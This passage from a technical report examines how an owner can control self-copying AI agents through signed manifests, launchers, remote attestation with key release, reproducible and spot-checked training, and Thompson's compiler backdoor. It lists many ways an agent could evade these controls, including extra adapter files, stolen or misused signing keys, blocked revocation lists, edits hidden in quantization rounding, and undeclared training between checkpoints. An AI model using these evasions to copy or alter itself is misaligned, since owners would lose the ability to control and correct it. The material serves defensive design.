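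Large companies already use the format. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalog, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs its Granite models and switched from keyless signing to a conventional certificate with version 5.0, though its *Granite trust, safety and security* still calls signing "an experimental feature". Google's model-sharing site Kaggle tested automatically signing each model under the uploader's identity, as OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports. In all three cases the publisher provides a signature, and whoever runs the model decides whether to check it.

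### A rule for starting successors

An operator could use the same signatures to control which copies of an agent may run. The rule would be that no successor starts unless an approved key has signed its manifest. A launcher, a program that the agent can call but not modify, would test four things:

1. The manifest has a valid signature from a key on the launcher's list of approved keys.
2. Every file in the manifest is present and has the right hash.
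3. The directory contains no other files.
4. The owner has not withdrawn this version.

The successor does not start if any test fails or the launcher cannot complete it. With keyless signing, the launcher would keep a list of approved accounts instead of keys.

Many data centers already run their programs on clusters of machines with an admission step, where the cluster can reject a program before starting it. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a cluster that read a list of a model's components at this step and refused the model because of its license, even though the model was signed. A launcher could reject a withdrawn version in the same way.

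#### A copy that passes

Suppose the shop's owner has approved version 7 of the email agent. Its 52 gigabytes of weights fill eleven files, and the adapter, the layout description and the tokenizer bring the total to fourteen. The owner signs the manifest on a laptop that the agent cannot reach.

When mail piles up, the agent requests a copy on a second server. The launcher transfers the fourteen files and the signature file. It checks the signature against the owner's public key, confirms that version 7 is still current, and hashes the files. All fourteen hashes match, so the new agent starts. The owner doesn't need to be present, because one signature is enough for every exact copy of version 7.

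#### A copy that fails

Now suppose the agent first edits one tensor, a block of weights, in the fourth file. Changing even one number out of 26 billion gives that file a different hash. Thirteen files match and one doesn't, so the launcher does not start the copy.

The agent could replace the old hash in the manifest with the new one, but the owner's signature would no longer match the manifest. It could sign the new manifest with its own key, but that key is not on the approved list. It could also leave the fourteen files alone and put the change in an extra adapter file. The OMS tool normally rejects files that are not listed in the manifest, but it has an option to ignore them. A launcher using that option would accept the directory, and the new agent might then load the extra adapter.

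If the rule holds, new variants of the signed files can arise only as fast as the owner approves them. An owner who signs twelve releases a year adds at most twelve variants a year, whether the agents make a hundred copies or a million. Selection can still favor some approved releases over others. The rule covers only the signed directory, and operators may keep configuration files, prompts and memory elsewhere because these change often.

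### Where the rule breaks

#### Approval is not good behavior

Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, points out that a stored hash can show that bytes have not changed, but not "whether they were ever the right bytes". A signature also shows that a particular key holder approved them. If the owner approves a model with an undetected tendency to copy itself too often, the launcher will preserve that tendency in every successor. CoSAI accepts that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. It proposes that producers also sign claims about a model, such as its score on a particular test. A launcher could require such a claim, which would make the test harder to skip, but the test might still miss the problem.

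Google also assumes that nobody has compromised the training computers. When an agent fine-tunes its own successor, the agent may control those computers. Signing the model immediately after training protects a human team against later tampering, but in this case the signature would also cover any changes the agent had already made.

#### An agent with access to the key

Signing takes one command, so an agent that can read the secret key can approve any change it makes. A hardware device that never releases the key prevents the agent from copying the key, but the device will still sign for any program that supplies the right PIN. Red Hat's tool can read that PIN from a file.

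Keyless signing makes security depend on the account used to sign. Sigstore accepts people's accounts and automated identities, including GitHub workflows that build and release software. An agent that writes software may be able to change such a workflow. Nesbitt (2026) notes in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that a compromised workflow can publish a malicious release using its own identity. Sigstore's certificates are short-lived, but Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a flaw in Sigstore that let someone turn one stolen login token into permanent signing access.

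The Sigstore project aims to have machine-learning libraries sign a model automatically whenever a training program saves it. This would help companies trace their models, but if the launcher trusted the training program's identity, an agent could approve a successor simply by saving it. For self-copying agents, saving and approving have to be separate. The agent could submit a proposed successor to a machine it cannot otherwise access, where a person decides whether to sign. The launcher could also require signatures from two people, so that stealing or misusing one key would not be enough to approve a successor.

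#### Old versions that stay valid

Suppose version 7 copies itself too often, and the owner signs version 8 to replace it. Version 7's files still match its manifest and its signature is still valid, so it passes the first three tests indefinitely. Keyless signing doesn't solve this, because verifiers are supposed to accept a signature after its certificate has expired.

The fourth test therefore needs up-to-date information. The owner could publish a list of withdrawn versions, but an agent could keep version 7 in circulation by blocking the launcher from downloading the latest list. It is safer for the owner to sign a statement that names the current version and expires after, say, 24 hours. The launcher starts nothing without an unexpired statement, so version 7 can produce new copies for at most another day. Copies that are already running continue until somebody stops them. The Update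 Framework, a system for distributing software updates, uses expiring lists for the same reason.

If someone steals the signing key, the owner has to remove it from the approved list, which also blocks every good version signed with it until the owner signs those again. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a hierarchy of keys. A root key stays in secure hardware for years and signs model-signing keys that last only months. The owner can then replace a stolen model-signing key without changing the root key that launchers trust.

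#### Checks that do not stop anything

A check only helps if the program that loads the model acts on the result. The result must also be correct. Sigstore's *Releases* records a bug, fixed in version 1.0.1, that let the OMS command-line tool report success after a failed verification. Even a launcher that acted on the reported result would have started the copy with the edited tensor.

The agent might also swap a file after the launcher checks it but before the machine loads it. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, warn about this gap when an ordinary processor checks the file and a graphics processor runs the model. Gan and Ghodsi narrow the gap by hashing the weights after they reach the graphics processor's memory. Proving to someone elsewhere what the machine has loaded requires attestation. Pogorelec (2026),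 in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports on a proposal to use attestation to tie weights to particular machines, though the proposal's public demonstration used synthetic evidence and no real chips. An edited copy also starts as easily as an approved one on any host that never runs the launcher.

### Harmless changes that alter the hash

Operators often change a model's files for good reasons. They split the weights into smaller files for easier downloading, convert them to a format that another program can read, or store each number with fewer bits (quantization) so that the model fits on a cheaper machine. After any of these changes, the files fail a check against the original manifest.

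| Change | Effect on the weights | Hashes of files | Hashes of individual tensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the weights into different files | None | Change | Stay the same |
| Converting to another format at the same precision | Usually none | Change | Usually stay the same |
| Quantizing from 16 bits to 4 | Nearly every number changes slightly | Change | Change |
| Editing one tensor | One block changes | One changes | One changes |

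Hashing each tensor separately would deal with the first two cases, because the hashes would no longer depend on how the files are arranged. Red Hat's tool currently hashes only files and pieces of files. Gan and Ghodsi's program can hash each layer of a network, which also shows where an edit occurred.

An exact hash can't show that a quantized model is a harmless variant of its original, so CoSAI recommends that the producer sign every derived model separately. Each model must be hashed before it is signed. Spoczynski and Melara estimate that if a company had 10,000 variants averaging 50 gigabytes each, an ordinary processor would need 50 to 100 hours to hash them all once.

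Sharif proposes a signed record of how a model was quantized. It contains hashes of the original model, the quantized model and the conversion program, along with the quantization method and each layer's maximum error and mean squared error. A launcher could accept a quantized copy if the record traces back to an approved original and the errors are below a set limit. The proposal was an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and expired in October 2026.

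An error limit alone would be weak protection against an agent that performs the conversion itself. Quantization rounds each number up or down, and an agent could choose the direction for billions of numbers while keeping every error small. The owner can detect this by repeating the conversion with the approved program and comparing hashes, provided the program always rounds the same way. But repeating the conversion won't help if someone has altered the original so that ordinary rounding makes it harmful. Sharif cites research reporting an 88.7% success rate for attacks that hid harmful behavior until the model was quantized. The owner therefore has to test both the original and the quantized model before approving the quantized one.

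Every conversion should also start from the original release. Otherwise, rounding errors could build up over generations, even if each conversion stayed within the limit.

Selection can still act on differences between approved conversions. At 4 bits per number, the 52-gigabyte model shrinks to about 13 gigabytes, so it transfers in under two minutes and fits on cheaper machines. If agents can choose which approved version to copy, the compressed one may well spread fastest, along with any change in behavior that the compression caused.

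## Attestation of the model that is actually running

If the agent rents the second server itself and controls everything on it, it could copy the fourteen signed files there, run edited weights from another directory, and truthfully report to the owner that every hash matched. Remote attestation gives the owner better evidence than the agent's report, because the server's hardware signs a record of what the server loaded.

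### From measurement to permission

*RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) describes the Internet Engineering Task Force's general architecture for remote attestation, known as RATS. The attester is the machine being checked, here the second server. The verifier examines the attester's evidence. The relying party acts on the verifier's result, for example by sending the server a key. One organization can take several roles, so the shop's owner might run both the verifier and the service that holds the keys.

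The attester starts by measuring its software, which means hashing each piece before running it. Code in permanent memory hashes the bootloader (the program that starts the operating system), the bootloader hashes the core of the operating system, and the operating system can hash the programs it runs. An altered bootloader cannot hide, because the layer below recorded its hash before it ran. The hashes go into registers that software can add to but not overwrite:

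new value = hash(old value, new measurement)

The register's final value depends on every measurement and their order. Malicious software that starts late can add entries, but it has no practical way to restore the register to a value that excludes its own entry.

The verifier then sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before. The hardware signs the register values together with the nonce. The verifier would reject a recording of an earlier answer because it would contain an old nonce.

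The verifier needs information from two other parties to assess the answer. An endorser, usually the chip's manufacturer, provides certificates showing that the signing key belongs to a real chip. A reference value provider, usually whoever built the approved software, supplies the hashes that the measurements should match. If the certificates are valid and the measurements match, the verifier informs the relying party, which might release a decryption key or let the server join a network. An owner could also require this result before allowing an agent to copy itself.

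Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to deliver the result. In the passport model, the attester collects a signed result from the verifier and shows it to relying parties. In the background-check model, the relying party forwards the attester's evidence to the verifier and waits for the result. Background checks suit self-copying agents better, because a server could keep using a passport until it expired, even after the owner had withdrawn version 7.

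### What the hardware measures by default

Attestation for AI models mostly builds on confidential computing, in which a processor isolates and encrypts part of a machine's memory so that even the machine's operating system cannot read it. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP do this for a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) explains that the processor hashes the virtual machine's initial memory at launch and includes that hash in the signed evidence.

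Graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of a model's calculations, need their own evidence. NVIDIA burns a secret signing key into each of its newer GPUs during manufacture. The GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). A sample of GPU evidence published by Intel (2026) gives the hardware model and the driver and firmware versions, and shows that secure boot is on, debugging is off and the nonce matches. It contains nothing about the weights, so servers running version 7 and an edited copy could produce the same evidence. Intel warns that GPU evidence is incomplete by itself, because the confidential virtual machine on the main processor sets up the GPU's encrypted connection and manages the data that passes through it.

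The main processor's evidence normally leaves out the weights too. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI laboratory Anthropic, recommends that the protected program be a generic loader that works with many models. A loader like this rarely has to change, and outsiders can audit it without seeing anyone's weights, but its measurement is the same whichever weights it loads.

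### Adding the model to the evidence

The loader can close this gap by hashing the weights as it reads them and adding the hash to the evidence before the hardware signs it. The verifier can rely on this hash if it recognizes the loader's own measurement and trusts the loader to report correctly. Other parts of an agent need similar additions to the evidence.

| Part of the agent | In the evidence by default? | What the operator can add |
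|---|---|---|
| Firmware and GPU driver | Yes | Reference values to compare with |
| Inference code (the program that runs the model) | Only if the measured image contains it | A measured policy listing its hash |
| Weights | No | A hash computed by the loader |
| Adapters | No | A hash of every adapter loaded |
| System prompt | No | A hash for each session or request |
| Sampling settings | No | A measured file that requests cannot override |

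Researchers have built systems that make several of these additions. In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) used an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU to produce signed evidence about operations such as chat sessions. Their program measures an operation together with its inputs and outputs, and combines the result with the GPU's evidence. This added less than 11% to the running time of common operations. To save work, *KNOX* (2026) hashes the weights once per run and only the input and output at each call. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) measures the base model and its adapter together, and uses a further signed record to tie them to the system prompt and the output.

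Sampling settings, which control how randomly a model chooses its next word, are harder to verify. Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, notes that a verifier can reject a report with the wrong settings but generally can't rerun the request to confirm that the program applied the right ones. The same request can give slightly different results even on the same type of GPU, so the verifier has to rely on the inference code. This is reasonable if the code is measured and has no option to override the approved file.

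### Current deployments

The AI company Cohere offers a service called Model Vault Encrypted. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, its models run inside a confidential virtual machine on Intel or AMD hardware, and Intel's Trust Authority service verifies the attestation evidence. The service is mainly meant to protect privacy, so neither the host's operating system nor the cloud operator can read the machine's memory. Cohere's *Security Model* lists remaining risks, including side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing. The cloud operator can also still stop or restart the environment, which Cohere treats as a risk to availability. This control is useful for self-copying agents, because the isolation would hide an unapproved agent's activity from the host as effectively as an approved agent's, but the host could still switch the agent off.

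NVIDIA has a reference architecture for AI developers who want to run private models on their customers' machines. The developer delivers encrypted weights, and a key service releases the decryption key only after attestation. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* requires the developer to register the hash of the virtual machine's image before the service releases any production keys. The template also disables remote login and administrator command-line access inside the virtual machine, which removes two easy ways to change the software after it passes attestation.

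*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that the encrypted link between processor and GPU slows a model with 8 billion parameters by less than 7% and barely slows one with 70 billion.

### A successor that needs a key

Suppose the shop replaces its freely downloadable model with a private one of the same size. The owner encrypts the 52 gigabytes of weights and stores the key in a key service that the agent cannot administer. The owner also approves a virtual machine image containing the loader, the inference code and the manifest for version 7. The agent's tools run outside this virtual machine.

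When the agent asks for a copy on an approved second server, the process broadly follows NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*:

1. The launcher transfers the encrypted weights and starts the approved image.
2. The verifier sends a fresh nonce.
3. The new virtual machine creates a temporary pair of keys and keeps the secret one in its protected memory. It sends the public one to the verifier, along with signed evidence from the processor and the GPU.
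4. The verifier checks the signatures, the nonce, the firmware, the security settings and the image's measurement.
5. The key service encrypts the key for the weights with the temporary public key and sends it.
6. The loader decrypts the weights in protected memory, compares their hashes with the manifest, and starts the model.

Suppose the agent tries to start a successor somewhere else. If it copies the encrypted files to an ordinary rented server, the successor cannot read the 52 gigabytes of data because that server has no trusted hardware to sign evidence. If the agent rents a confidential server but changes the loader to save the decrypted weights to disk, the image's measurement changes and the verifier rejects it. Old evidence from the first server also fails because its nonce is out of date.

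The agent could also forward the new nonce to the first server, get fresh evidence there and present it as the successor's. The evidence would pass, but the key service would encrypt its reply with the first server's temporary public key, and the successor would not have the secret key needed to read it.

An agent might succeed in copying itself if it rents a confidential server from another company and starts the unmodified image there, because every measurement would match. The copy is exact, so it adds no variation, but it runs on a machine the owner did not choose. Birkholz and colleagues note that a manufacturer's endorsement does not show who owns a device. The key service therefore needs a list of the particular machines that may receive the key.

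#### Ways around the key service

An agent that can change the key service's rules does not need to meet them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that somebody who takes over a model owner's cloud administrator account could edit the rules and decrypt the weights directly. This weakness is realistic because many software agents have access to cloud accounts. To reduce the risk, an owner can run the key service on a separate machine or inside protected memory. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline until somebody needs a key.

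They also recommend logging every use of the key. For self-copying agents, this log would be more informative than a log of signatures, because each newly started machine needs its own key release. An owner could count and limit these releases. The count might still understate the number of running instances, since one machine can run several after receiving the key once.

The agent's tools should run outside the protected virtual machine because the decrypted weights are inside it. If the agent could run commands there, it might read its own weights and send them to a server that doesn't require a key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic allow the protected program only a narrow connection to the outside and require that it never send decrypted weights through that connection.

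Key release gives much less control over the shop's original model, because a successor can download those weights freely without a key. It would still protect the shop's adapter if the owner encrypted the adapter. The owner could also have the service release the passwords for the mail account and payment system only to attested machines. An unattested successor could then run, but it could not use the shop's accounts unless its parent had passed on the passwords.

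### Changes after the machine has passed

A fresh nonce proves that the signature is recent, but the measurements inside it may date from when the machine started. Birkholz and colleagues add that a machine's state can change immediately after it produces evidence. Confidential hardware makes such changes harder, because programs outside the virtual machine can't write to its memory. A change is more likely to come from the approved software itself, through a bug or a feature that updates the model while it runs.

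Linux can keep measuring files as programs open them, and Imamura describes how the append-only registers protect the resulting log. These measurements would record a new weight file but miss a program that edits weights already in memory. *AttestLLM* (2025), designed for models on personal devices, repeats its checks while the model generates text. After a set number of tokens, it tests randomly chosen layers for a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies the genuine model.

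Suppose a model has 32 layers, somebody has altered one, and each round tests four. If testing the altered layer always reveals the change, each round has a 12.5% chance of catching it, and the chance of missing it for 20 rounds is 0.875^20, or about 7%. With one round every 100 tokens, the model would have written 2,000 tokens by then, more than enough for a successor's new instructions. A small edit might also leave the watermark intact.

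Repeated attestation can also stop agents that are already running, which checking signatures at startup does not do. Birkholz and colleagues describe a hardware watchdog, a timer that restarts a machine unless it regularly receives fresh, positive attestation results. If the owner withdrew version 7, the verifier would stop approving it, and a machine with a watchdog would restart. The agent would then need the key again, and the key service would not release it.

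#### Adapters loaded while the model runs

An adapter can change a model's behavior without changing the base weights in their file or in memory. For a block of weights W and an input x, the base model computes Wx. With an adapter made of two thin strips, B and A, the result becomes

Wx + BAx

An adapter leaves the numbers in W unchanged, so their hash stays the same. But the adapter could make an agent copy itself more often, and the agent could pass the adapter to its successors as a small file.

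Swapping adapters is also normal. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes base models and adapters as assets that can be managed separately, so operators can combine one public model with many specialized adapters. Evidence about such a system has to identify the adapter used for each answer.

Recording every adapter in an append-only register would reveal an unapproved one at the next attestation, but by then the machine would already have the key and might have started successors. It is safer for the loader to accept only adapters listed in the approved manifest.

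### What a verifier still has to trust

Attestation, like a signature, identifies software but does not evaluate it. Imamura therefore proposes running an audit inside trusted hardware, which then signs the result together with a hash of what was audited. The prototype ran a security scanner on Python code, but the design also allows audits of model weights. An owner could use such an audit to prove that a particular test ran on the exact weights a successor will load. Because a developer could run many audits and show only the favorable ones, Imamura advises relying parties to specify in advance which audits they require.

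The evidence also depends on the company that made the chip. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) notes that attestation shifts trust to the vendor's keys and firmware, and that confidential-GPU attestation does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Trusted hardware is designed mainly to resist software attacks. In 2025 and 2026, researchers published physical attacks that weaken its root of trust if an attacker has physical access to the machine.

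Cryptographic proofs of a model's calculations remove the need to trust a chip, but they take a lot of computation to produce. FlashProve, one of the most efficient systems, takes 71 to 93 times as long per GPU to produce a proof as an eight-GPU server takes to process the prompt. The proof is for a version of the model that uses integer arithmetic, whose results can differ from those of the model as it normally runs.

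### A proposed record of a model's whole life

Sharif's Internet-Draft of March 2026 proposes linking a signed record of a model's training data to later records of its weights, any quantization, its deployment and each output. Each record contains the hash of the one before, so someone who receives an answer could trace it back to a deployment, then to a set of weights, then to a declared collection of training data.

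The deployment record comes closest to attestation. It contains the hash of the deployed weights, evidence from the hardware, and the public key for checking signatures on the model's outputs. The format has no fields for adapters, system prompts or sampling settings, so two agents with different instructions could present the same weight hash.

Sharif's individual proposal lapsed in October 2026, apparently without a renewal or replacement, and the Internet Engineering Task Force has not adopted it as a standard. Tsyrulnikov's July 2026 draft, also an individual proposal, covers only signed receipts for single answers, and Tsyrulnikov describes it as a possible component of a framework like Sharif's. The receipts cover the main processor but not the GPU. The draft expires in January 2027 unless Tsyrulnikov renews it.

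Sharif's format also has no field for a parent in the record for ordinary weights, although a quantized model's record lists the model it came from. A fine-tuned successor could therefore have a complete chain of valid signatures without identifying the agent whose weights it inherited.

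## Rebuilding a successor to verify how it was trained

Suppose the shop's agent wants to train a successor on the past year's customer emails. The training will produce a new adapter, so the owner has no approved hash to compare it with. The owner can instead treat the training as a reproducible build, which a second machine can repeat from the inputs the agent declares.

### Reproducible builds in ordinary software

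Software distributors face the same problem with every new release. Programmers write source code, which other people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into a binary, the file of machine instructions that a computer runs. Hardly anyone can read a binary, so an attacker who controls the build machine could add something that isn't in the source without being noticed.

A reproducible build exposes the addition, because rebuilding without it gives a different file. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* requires the rebuilder to have the same source code, build environment and instructions. Developers have to remove all other variation between builds. For example, a build must not record the current time in the file, and it must always write its output in the same order.

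The Linux distribution Debian applies this standard to more than 20,000 packages. As *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026) explains, the original build machine records its settings and the exact versions of its tools. An independent rebuilder downloads the source, recreates that environment, builds the package and compares its SHA-256 hash with that of the official version. If the hashes differ, a program called diffoscope helps find out why. Debian's *Reproducible builds* lists what may differ between the two machines, including the clock, the processor, the number of cores and the kernel version. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to corrupt the rebuilders' machines in the same way as the official one.

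Debian needed about a decade of small repairs to raise its share of reproducible packages from 24% to 96%. The share for the next release was above 98% by May 2026, according to Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing*. That month, Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that new packages would have to pass the reproducibility test to enter that release, although Gevers (2026) added in a follow-up that there would be exceptions.

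### A compiler that passed on a hidden change

Rebuilding only works if the build tools are trustworthy. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described adding two instructions to a compiler's source code. The first made the compiler insert a backdoor whenever it compiled the Unix login program. The second made it insert both instructions whenever it compiled a compiler. After compiling this source once, Thompson could delete the additions from it, and the compiled compiler would still insert them into new versions of itself.

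The compiler's source code was then clean, but its binary still contained both instructions. Programmers build each new version of a compiler with the previous one, so every later version inherited them. Reading the source would not reveal them, and neither would rebuilding the compiler, because everyone who rebuilt it with the infected version would get the same infected binary and the same hash.

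Thompson tried this on a real system. Schneier on Security's *Countering "Trusting Trust"* recounts that Thompson could log in with full privileges and no password, and that the victim noticed nothing even after inspecting the binaries, because the compiler had also altered the inspection program. According to the notes in *Trusting Trust*, a colleague eventually found that the compiler grew by one byte every time it compiled itself. A bug in the hidden code was lengthening a piece of text in each generation, so each new compiler inherited a slightly changed version of that code.

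An agent that trains its successor resembles a compiler that builds the next compiler. If the agent can alter the training software, it could give its successor a habit that the declared data would not produce, including the habit of altering the software again when training the next agent.

### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, gives a way to detect Thompson's attack. It uses a second compiler, T, to test the suspect compiler, A:

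1. Compile A's source code with T. The result, A1, contains different machine instructions from A because T translates differently, but it should behave as A's source code specifies.
2. Compile A's source code again, this time with A1. The result is A2.
3. Compare A2 with A, bit for bit.

If A is clean, A and A2 should be identical, because compilers that behave the same way produced both from the same source code. If A contains Thompson's hidden instructions, A2 will lack them and the two will not match. T can have other flaws as long as it has no hidden instructions that would affect this test. Wheeler proved the method formally and demonstrated it on three compilers, including the widely used GCC.

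This method does not carry over directly to trained weights. It works because a programming language defines what a program should do, so one compiler can stand in for a very different one. Parent models cannot be swapped this way, because if the owner trained another company's model on the same emails, the weights would be different whether or not the shop's agent had cheated. The parent's weights also have no source code in the ordinary sense. The closest equivalent is the data and program that produced them, and the developers of most open models have not released enough of these for anyone to repeat the training.

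The owner can still repeat the training on different equipment. If an independently written training program on another manufacturer's chips produces exactly the same adapter, a hidden change in the first company's software or hardware is unlikely to have affected the result. However, the two adapters must match bit for bit, and ordinary training often fails to reproduce a result that exactly even on one system.

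### Why repeating a training run gives different weights

Computers round most of their arithmetic, so the order of a sum can change its result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by the company Thinking Machines Lab, has a simple example with three numbers:

(0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 = 0

0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) = 0.1

A standard 64-bit number holds about 16 significant digits. In the first line, adding 0.1 to 10^20 requires 22 digits, so the computer rounds the 0.1 away before subtracting.

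Training consists largely of long sums, and a GPU computes each one by splitting it among thousands of small processors and combining their partial results. Some programs add each partial result as soon as it is ready, so the order depends on which processor finishes first. Training software may also time several versions of a calculation and use the fastest, which can vary between runs. Changing the number of GPUs splits the sums in different places. Each discrepancy is tiny, but they can grow because every training step starts from the weights the last one produced. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same web text with AMD and NVIDIA chips. With the manufacturers' standard software, the training losses (a measure of the model's errors) differed from the first step onward, typically by 0.75% and at most by 13%.

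*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists several other problems. One chip may round once when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third, while another rounds twice. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, whereas NVIDIA's keep them by default. The same random seed (the starting number for a random number generator) produces different numbers on different kinds of chip. The program that feeds examples to the model may change their order when the number of GPUs changes.

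Batch size matters most when a model generates text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation in models' answers to servers that process requests in batches, because batch size changes with demand and affects the order in which the GPU adds numbers. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites a test of a 7-billion-parameter model in which batch size, GPU count and GPU generation together shifted accuracy by up to nine percentage points. So if the shop's agent writes some of its successor's training examples, the owner might be unable to reproduce them. The simplest solution is to save the examples and treat them as declared data.

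### Making training repeatable

Training is easiest to repeat on the same number of GPUs of the same model, with the same software. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) put the overhead of bit-exact training at 1.6 to 8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. The overhead rises steeply if individual layers of the model are split among GPUs, because the available deterministic settings then reduce communication speed by 64 to 89%. Large developers can still make training deterministic, as DeepSeek did for the entire training system of DeepSeek-V4, a leading Chinese model.

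*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that separate GPUs of the same model produced identical outputs when generating text, with no loss of speed. Making the output independent of batch size, however, slows generation. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab's method for this gave identical answers in 1,000 runs of an 8-billion-parameter model but reduced throughput by about 61.5%, and that another team later cut the loss to about 34%.

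Matching results across different kinds of chip is harder, and researchers have done it in two ways. Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, made every chip add numbers in the same order and follow the same rounding rules. They trained OPEN-1B, a 1.6-billion-parameter model, this way on 400 billion tokens. They published the data, a hash for each of the 80,957 training steps and a full checkpoint (a saved copy of the training state) every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU or an Apple computer and compare hashes. The training ran five to seven times slower than with standard software.

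Rhyner and colleagues instead made the sums exact, so their order no longer matters. Their method is for models that train with 4-bit numbers. In each sum, all the products are whole-number multiples of one small unit. If a_k and b_k are the whole numbers multiplied in the k-th product, no order of addition can cause rounding as long as

|a_1 b_1| + |a_2 b_2| + ... < 2^24

because a standard 32-bit number holds every whole number up to 2^24 exactly. About 99% of the matrix-multiplication results in one test met this condition. The program checks the condition as it runs and uses a slower, exact method where the check fails. With this method, the 8-billion-parameter model had identical weights on AMD and NVIDIA chips after 200 steps. Training three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters took 12 to 60% longer than ordinary 4-bit training on large inputs, and up to 77% longer on smaller ones.

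Other methods tolerate small differences. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes a proposal by Srivastava and colleagues (2024) to round intermediate results so that errors do not build up. *OVIG* (2026) compares gradients, the numbers that determine how each training step changes the weights, and accepts differences within a range measured on honest runs. This avoids the overhead of exact arithmetic, but unlike an exact comparison, it could let an agent push the weights slightly in a direction of its choice at every step while staying within the permitted range.

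### Repeating the whole run

For the shop's adapter, the owner can simply repeat all the training. The agent submits a list containing:

- the hash of the parent's weights
- the training examples, in order
- the training program and the versions of its libraries
- the settings, including the random seed
- the model and number of GPUs.

A machine that the agent cannot reach then repeats the training from this list and compares the two adapters' hashes. This takes only another few hours on one GPU. The owner could also skip the comparison and deploy the rebuilt adapter, since the agent never had access to that copy.

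Large training runs are expensive to repeat. Training OPEN-1B, a small model by current standards, took 48 GPUs 28 days. A second complete run would double the cost.

### Spot-checking a long run

Repeating only parts of the run takes less compute than repeating all of it. The trainer saves checkpoints during training and publishes all their hashes. An auditor then picks some of the segments between checkpoints at random, repeats the training in each from its starting checkpoint, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The auditor has to pick the segments after the trainer publishes the hashes, because a trainer who knew the choice in advance could cheat only in the segments that nobody will check.

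Suppose the run has N segments and the agent altered k of them. A random check lands on an honest segment with probability 1 − k/N, so the chance that m checks all miss the altered ones is about

(1 − k/N)^m

For a run with 1,000 segments, this gives:

| Altered segments | Chance of a miss with 30 checks | With 100 checks | With 300 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 90% | 74% |
| 10 | 74% | 37% | 5% |
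| 100 | 4% | 0.003% | Practically zero |

(The formula slightly overstates the chance of a miss because it allows the auditor to pick the same segment twice. With one altered segment, the exact chance is 1 − m/N, or 70% for 300 checks.)

Spot-checking is therefore good at catching widespread cheating but bad at catching a single alteration, which might be all the agent needs. The agent could pause the recorded run, privately train the weights on undeclared examples and then resume from the result. Every other segment would replay perfectly. To make this harder, the auditor can measure how far the weights moved in each segment and always recheck the largest jumps. If the agent spreads its change over many segments to avoid a large jump, it increases k, which makes random checks more effective.

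*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) automated this kind of check for models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Its program records a fingerprint of the weights at every update and replays a random 1% of updates during training. It slowed training by at most 19% and used at most 11% more memory. In tests with a 100-million-parameter model, it almost always detected data that had been inserted, removed or substituted at rates that earlier research had found effective for poisoning a model. But these tests spread the changes evenly over the run. When 1% of updates are checked, the chance of missing all of 300 bad updates is about 5%, while the chance of missing a single bad update is 99%.

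Their fast version also assumes that the trainer cannot forge or modify a disguised program that runs on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma built it for researchers competing on a leaderboard, where this assumption may be reasonable. It is riskier when the trainer is an agent that is good at reverse-engineering software.

For OPEN-1B, Donaghy and colleagues hope that many volunteers will each replay different steps until they have covered the whole run. At the speeds they measured, one GPU of the kind used in training would take about 15 minutes to replay a typical step. Full coverage would catch even a single altered step, but the volunteers together would do as much work as a full rerun. For the arithmetic, they would also all depend on Gensyn's library, which the company describes as proprietary. If the library contained a hidden change, every replay would reproduce it, as with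 Thompson's compiler. A second library, written independently to the same rounding rules, would provide some of the protection of Wheeler's method.

An older approach tests the checkpoints without repeating the training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), relies on a model doing unusually well for a while on examples it has just seen. An auditor can therefore test whether the trainer used the declared examples in roughly the declared order. Liu and Sharma point out that a model can show the expected pattern on all the declared examples and still have trained on others. The method is therefore poor at detecting undeclared training data, which is the main concern with a self-modifying agent.

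### Cryptographic proofs of training

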